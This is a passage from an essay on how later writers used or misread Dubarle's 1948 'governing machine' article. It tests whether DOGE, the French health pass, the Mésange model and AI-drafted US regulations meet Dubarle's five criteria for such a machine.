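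The English wording differs from Dubarle's French in three places. It changes "dream" to "imagine", which loses some of the irony, and *suppléer*, which means to make up for a lack, to "replace". It also moves the word "today". Dubarle wrote that the failings of politics were obvious today, three years after the war, but the English calls the minds and devices of politics "customary today", so a complaint about 1948 reads like a general remark about politicians.

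The cut matters more than the wording because it removes Dubarle's objections. The dream comes at the end of the eighth paragraph, and the obstacles, the two conditions for stability and the Leviathan all come in the tenth. Without them, "who knows?" reads as if Dubarle would be willing to try the machine. In the full article, he answers that the world in which it could work would be worse than hell for any lucid soul. The second quotation makes the misunderstanding more likely. Tiqqun attribute it to an unnamed "encyclopedist cybernetician" of the 1970s, who wonders whether collective life might one day become entirely rational, and the pairing makes Dubarle look like an earlier proponent of the same idea.

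According to Winn (2010), in *Reading The Cybernetic Hypothesis*, each of the eleven sections of Tiqqun's essay opens with one or two quotations, given without precise references, that the text then criticises. A reader who has learned to expect this will probably take Dubarle for another opponent.

Tiqqun argue that after the Second World War a new political fable replaced liberalism. Liberals had trusted individuals to produce order by pursuing their own interests, whereas in the new fable a system can program and reprogram all behaviour to ensure its own survival. One of their main examples is Abraham Moles, a French enthusiast for cybernetics, who hoped to manage a single world State so as to protect it from "all the accidents of the future". This is very close to the world city that Dubarle feared. They also cite the political scientist Karl Deutsch, whose *The Nerves of Government*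 (1963, though Tiqqun date it to 1953) described governing as coordinating flows of information. By their account, Deutsch wanted enough sensors to ensure that no information from the governed was lost.

Tiqqun and Dubarle disagree mainly about whether the machine works. Tiqqun write as if cybernetic government were already succeeding and could only be fought. Dubarle thought people's reactions might make it fail, but the epigraph leaves out both this doubt and the Leviathan. Tiqqun do, however, explain feedback, which Dubarle never did, using Wiener's predictor and the thermostat.

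The journalist Philippe Rivière also left out Dubarle's warning in a 2010 article about Cybersyn, the computer project of Salvador Allende's government in Chile. He quotes Dubarle on the fascinating prospects of steering human affairs rationally and on the dream of a governing machine, but takes his warning from Wiener, who says that people who hand their responsibility to a machine will see it come back to them on the whirlwind. This makes Dubarle look like the enthusiast and Wiener the sceptic, although Wiener was answering Dubarle's own warning about the machine.

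Pontoizeau casts Dubarle as Wiener's challenger, and Triclot reads the article as a dystopia. Both readings are closer to the text than the epigraph is. But quoting only the warning would mislead in the other direction, because Dubarle plainly admired the machines that fill most of the article.

### Pencolé and the quarrel over machines

Marc-Antoine Pencolé discusses the article at greater length in an essay on the governing machine, in a journal issue edited by Berns, Dilhac and colleagues (2023), *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle à travers les dispositifs et les pouvoirs*. Pencolé thinks the article's historical influence was probably modest. He values it as an example of how people in 1948 thought about machines and power, because he believes critics of AI have unknowingly inherited some of their assumptions.

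In his reading, the machine would destroy political action and the pursuit of happiness. Anyone who opposed the machine would have less information than it did, so opposition would always look illegitimate and could never be clever enough to win. The pursuit of happiness would be lost because even a benevolent machine would aim only at an average.

Pencolé describes the danger well but leaves out people's reactions. Dubarle thought opponents could spoil the machine's forecasts just by changing their behaviour, without needing more information than it has. Pencolé also calls the Leviathan the "only possible condition" of statistical happiness, whereas Dubarle says this of deliberate injustice. The change makes Dubarle seem to describe a bargain in which people give up power in return for happiness, when he had made the harsher claim that the happiness depends on the injustice.

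Pencolé places the article in what French writers called the quarrel over machines, which ran from the 1930s to the 1950s. The philosopher Henri Bergson had said that humanity's mechanical body had outgrown its soul. The novelist Georges Duhamel saw a struggle between the humanist and the automaton. Bernanos attacked technology as a false religion, while Mounier hoped it would free people from need so that they could lead a spiritual life. Pencolé objects that both sides treated the human and the technical as opposites from the start.

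He prefers the philosopher Simone Weil, who went to work in factories in the 1930s, and the sociologist Georges Friedmann. Both studied the surroundings in which people work, including tools and procedures. Friedmann held that people make their technology and are also made by it, so there is no purely human nature for machines to invade. Machines harm factory workers by shaping their bodies and habits while the workers have no say over the machines. A governing machine would do the same kind of harm if it shaped citizens who had no say over it.

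This criticism of Bernanos is convincing, but it fits Dubarle less well. Both of Dubarle's conditions for stability are relations between people in which the public stops reacting to those who govern it, and he was already complaining that the relationship ran one way.

The second half of Pencolé's essay is about the National Data Center that American officials proposed in 1965. It would have combined records from the census, the tax office, social security, the Federal Reserve and about a dozen other bodies. John W. Macy, a senior federal administrator, promoted the idea in a July 1966 magazine article on "automatic government", which made the public angrier. The lawyer Arthur Miller warned that the computer would collect information without limit and never erase it. A permanent record holds people to what they once did, even after they have changed.

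Pencolé thinks this debate was too narrow, because it set the individual's privacy against the State's efficiency and ignored what happens between people. He cites Virginia Eubanks's research on automated welfare in the United States, where the system led people who needed help to adopt norms of behaviour that social workers would not necessarily have accepted. This suggests a route to stability that Dubarle missed, because people who adjust to a system's categories become easier to forecast, even if they know about the system and don't defer to anyone.

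### Nosthoff's cybernetic Leviathan

The fullest rehabilitation of Dubarle as a critic is in a German book, *Kybernetik und Kritik* (Nosthoff, 2026), which gives him a section of about twelve pages on automated manipulation and the governing machine. The section's title, "The cybernetic Leviathan", takes its image from Dubarle's warning, whereas Tiqqun took theirs from his dream. Dubarle appears between the philosophers Hans Jonas and Günther Anders, both much better-known critics of technology. The section on Tiqqun comes more than three hundred pages later.

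The book covers the history of cybernetics and of its criticism. The Institute of Network Cultures' *Interview with Anna-Verena Nosthoff* (2026) describes its aim as a "genealogical reconstruction of cybernetics criticism". Nosthoff starts from a 2014 tweet by the data scientist Alex Pentland, who wrote that the word "cybernetics" had disappeared at MIT because cybernetics was everywhere, like air. She argues that today's digital technology combines the cybernetic logic of control with a neoliberal spirit, and that studies of digital capitalism go wrong when they treat the technology as only an effect of the economy.

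Her interest in disappearance bears on Dubarle's first condition. She quotes the computer scientist Mark Weiser, who wrote in 1991 that the most profound technologies are those that disappear into everyday life. If people no longer notice a system that forecasts their behaviour, a government or company could have the unaware public that Dubarle described without trying to paralyse anyone's awareness. But a single newspaper story about the system may be enough to make people notice it again.

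### Five tests

Marius Bertolucci went further than any of these readers in December 2025, when he argued that the time of the governing machine had come. His example was the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the team that Donald Trump set up in January 2025 to cut the federal government, with the businessman Elon Musk as its leading figure.

Dubarle's own description provides a way to check this. His governing machine does five things:

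1. It gathers information about society.
2. It forecasts what will probably happen under each measure the government could take.
3. It chooses the most favourable decision.
4. It coordinates all the separate decisions, and nobody else does.
5. It leaves everyone else to choose between ruin and cooperation.

A system has to pass all five tests to count, because any census passes the first and a powerful enough dictator passes the last two without a computer. Dubarle's idea is distinctive because the State gets its power over others from its forecasts and choices.

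The French health pass of 2021 is one of two simple cases that show how the tests work. It checked one fact about each person and applied a rule that Parliament had passed. It did not forecast or choose anything. It did put pressure on people, because they needed it to enter a café or take a long-distance train. Those without it could still get a temporary pass with a negative test, though from mid-October most unvaccinated people had to pay for the test.

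Mésange is the opposite case. It is an economic model that the French finance ministry and the national statistical office use to estimate how a measure such as a tax cut would affect output, prices and jobs. It is close to the first machine Dubarle imagined, which was for the economy, and it uses no AI. Ministers decide what to do with its results, and anyone who dislikes them can commission a different model.

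### The case of DOGE

DOGE did best on the first test. Its staff got access to government payment systems and personnel files. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified data with one another, and in June the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see Social Security records that a lower court had closed to them. These steps revived much of the ambition of the National Data Center. But most of the records were about individuals and the government's own business, and DOGE searched them for waste and fraud rather than using them to predict the economy or public opinion.

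DOGE fails on forecasting because no known DOGE system estimated what would happen if the government took a particular measure. Its best-documented AI tool sorted contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs into those to keep and those labelled "munchable", meaning that the department could cancel them. The label did not indicate how many patients would wait longer after a cancellation. The wider campaign of cuts shows the same lack of foresight. In February 2025 the Energy Department dismissed staff at the agency that looks after nuclear weapons, then called most of them back within days.

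The contract tool comes closer to passing the third test. According to a June 2025 ProPublica investigation, a DOGE engineer, Sahil Lavingia, wrote it with general-purpose AI models. It read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and wrongly valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each. It marked over 2,000 contracts as "munchable", and ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of these. Lavingia said that other people checked the contracts before a final decision, and that he would never advise anyone simply to follow his code's output.

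So officials made the decisions, but from a list that a machine had drawn up. How much this matters depends on how long reviewers have to check each contract. A reviewer with a day can easily overrule the tool, but one with two minutes will mostly confirm its results and will never see a wasteful contract that it missed.

DOGE was not the sole coordinator either, even within the government. In February 2025 federal employees received an email asking them to list five things they had done the previous week, and Musk announced that failing to reply would count as resignation. The Defense Department, the State Department and the FBI told their staff not to answer. In March Trump said that department heads, not Musk, were in charge of cuts to their staff. Musk left at the end of May, and by November the government's personnel director was saying that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body.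 DOGE had therefore largely dissolved by the time Bertolucci used it as an example, although some of its people and methods remained in the departments.

On the fifth test, the closest DOGE came to Dubarle's dilemma was an offer headed "Fork in the Road", emailed to most federal employees on 28 January 2025. They could resign and draw their pay until the end of September, or stay with no assurance of keeping their jobs. About 75,000 had accepted by mid-February. The offer required the power to dismiss people, but no forecast and no AI. It applied only to the government's own employees. Contractors, states and unions went to court and sometimes won, so unlike the players in Dubarle's dilemma, they had a workable alternative.

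The best argument for Bertolucci is that Dubarle's tests may be too strict. A government with a bad machine can still do much of the harm Dubarle feared if officials act on its output. Wiener had already seen a kind of governing machine in groups of people who applied a technique mechanically, and a team that cancels the contracts an AI lists would be one of these groups. In *DOGE Blitzkrieg*, Roberge, Chartier-Edwards and Galaretta (2026) focus on Musk as the man in charge, treating DOGE as his "artificial intelligence statecraft" and him as the prime example of a tech oligarchy. This fits Wiener's fear of people who use machines to control others.

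But this claim differs from Bertolucci's. If the power came from Musk's wealth and his position beside the president, it did not come from better forecasts, and it could end when the two men fell out, as they did in June 2025. DOGE was a political campaign that used some error-prone software, so it does not fit Dubarle's description of a governing machine.

### Drafting rules in 2026

A more ordinary use of AI may come closer to everyday government. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft new regulations. The department writes safety rules for aircraft, cars and pipelines, and its staff can take months or years to draft one. Its chief lawyer told colleagues that the rules only had to be good enough, not perfect.

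One could see part of a governing machine here because a regulation contains hundreds of small decisions, such as how often an operator must inspect a pipe. A minister who signs the text will not consider most of them, so in practice whoever writes the draft makes them. The argument against this view is that officials chose the subject and remained responsible for the result. American departments must also normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it takes effect. People affected by the rule can then respond publicly, and sue if the department ignores them.

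| System | Gathers information on society | Forecasts effects | Chooses | Coordinates everything | Leaves no alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health pass (2021) | One fact per person | No | No | No | Partly |
| Mésange | Yes, on the economy | Yes | No | No | No |
| DOGE (2025) | Partly | No | Drew up lists | No | For some federal staff |
| Gemini drafts (2026) | No | No | Some details | No | No |

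France was also considering how to use AI in government. In April 2026 the State inspectorates for finance, administration and social affairs completed a comparative report, *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026). Its subtitle refers to the "conditions of success", so the inspectorates were treating AI as something for existing offices to adopt rather than a replacement for them.

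None of these systems is a governing machine on its own, but a government could combine them. It could run an economic model on linked files and use a language model to turn the most promising result into a draft law. This combination might pass the first three tests, at least for economic policy, though its forecasts would be of doubtful quality. It would pass the fourth only if somebody did what no software can do and stopped courts, parliaments, local councils and rival ministries from making their own decisions.
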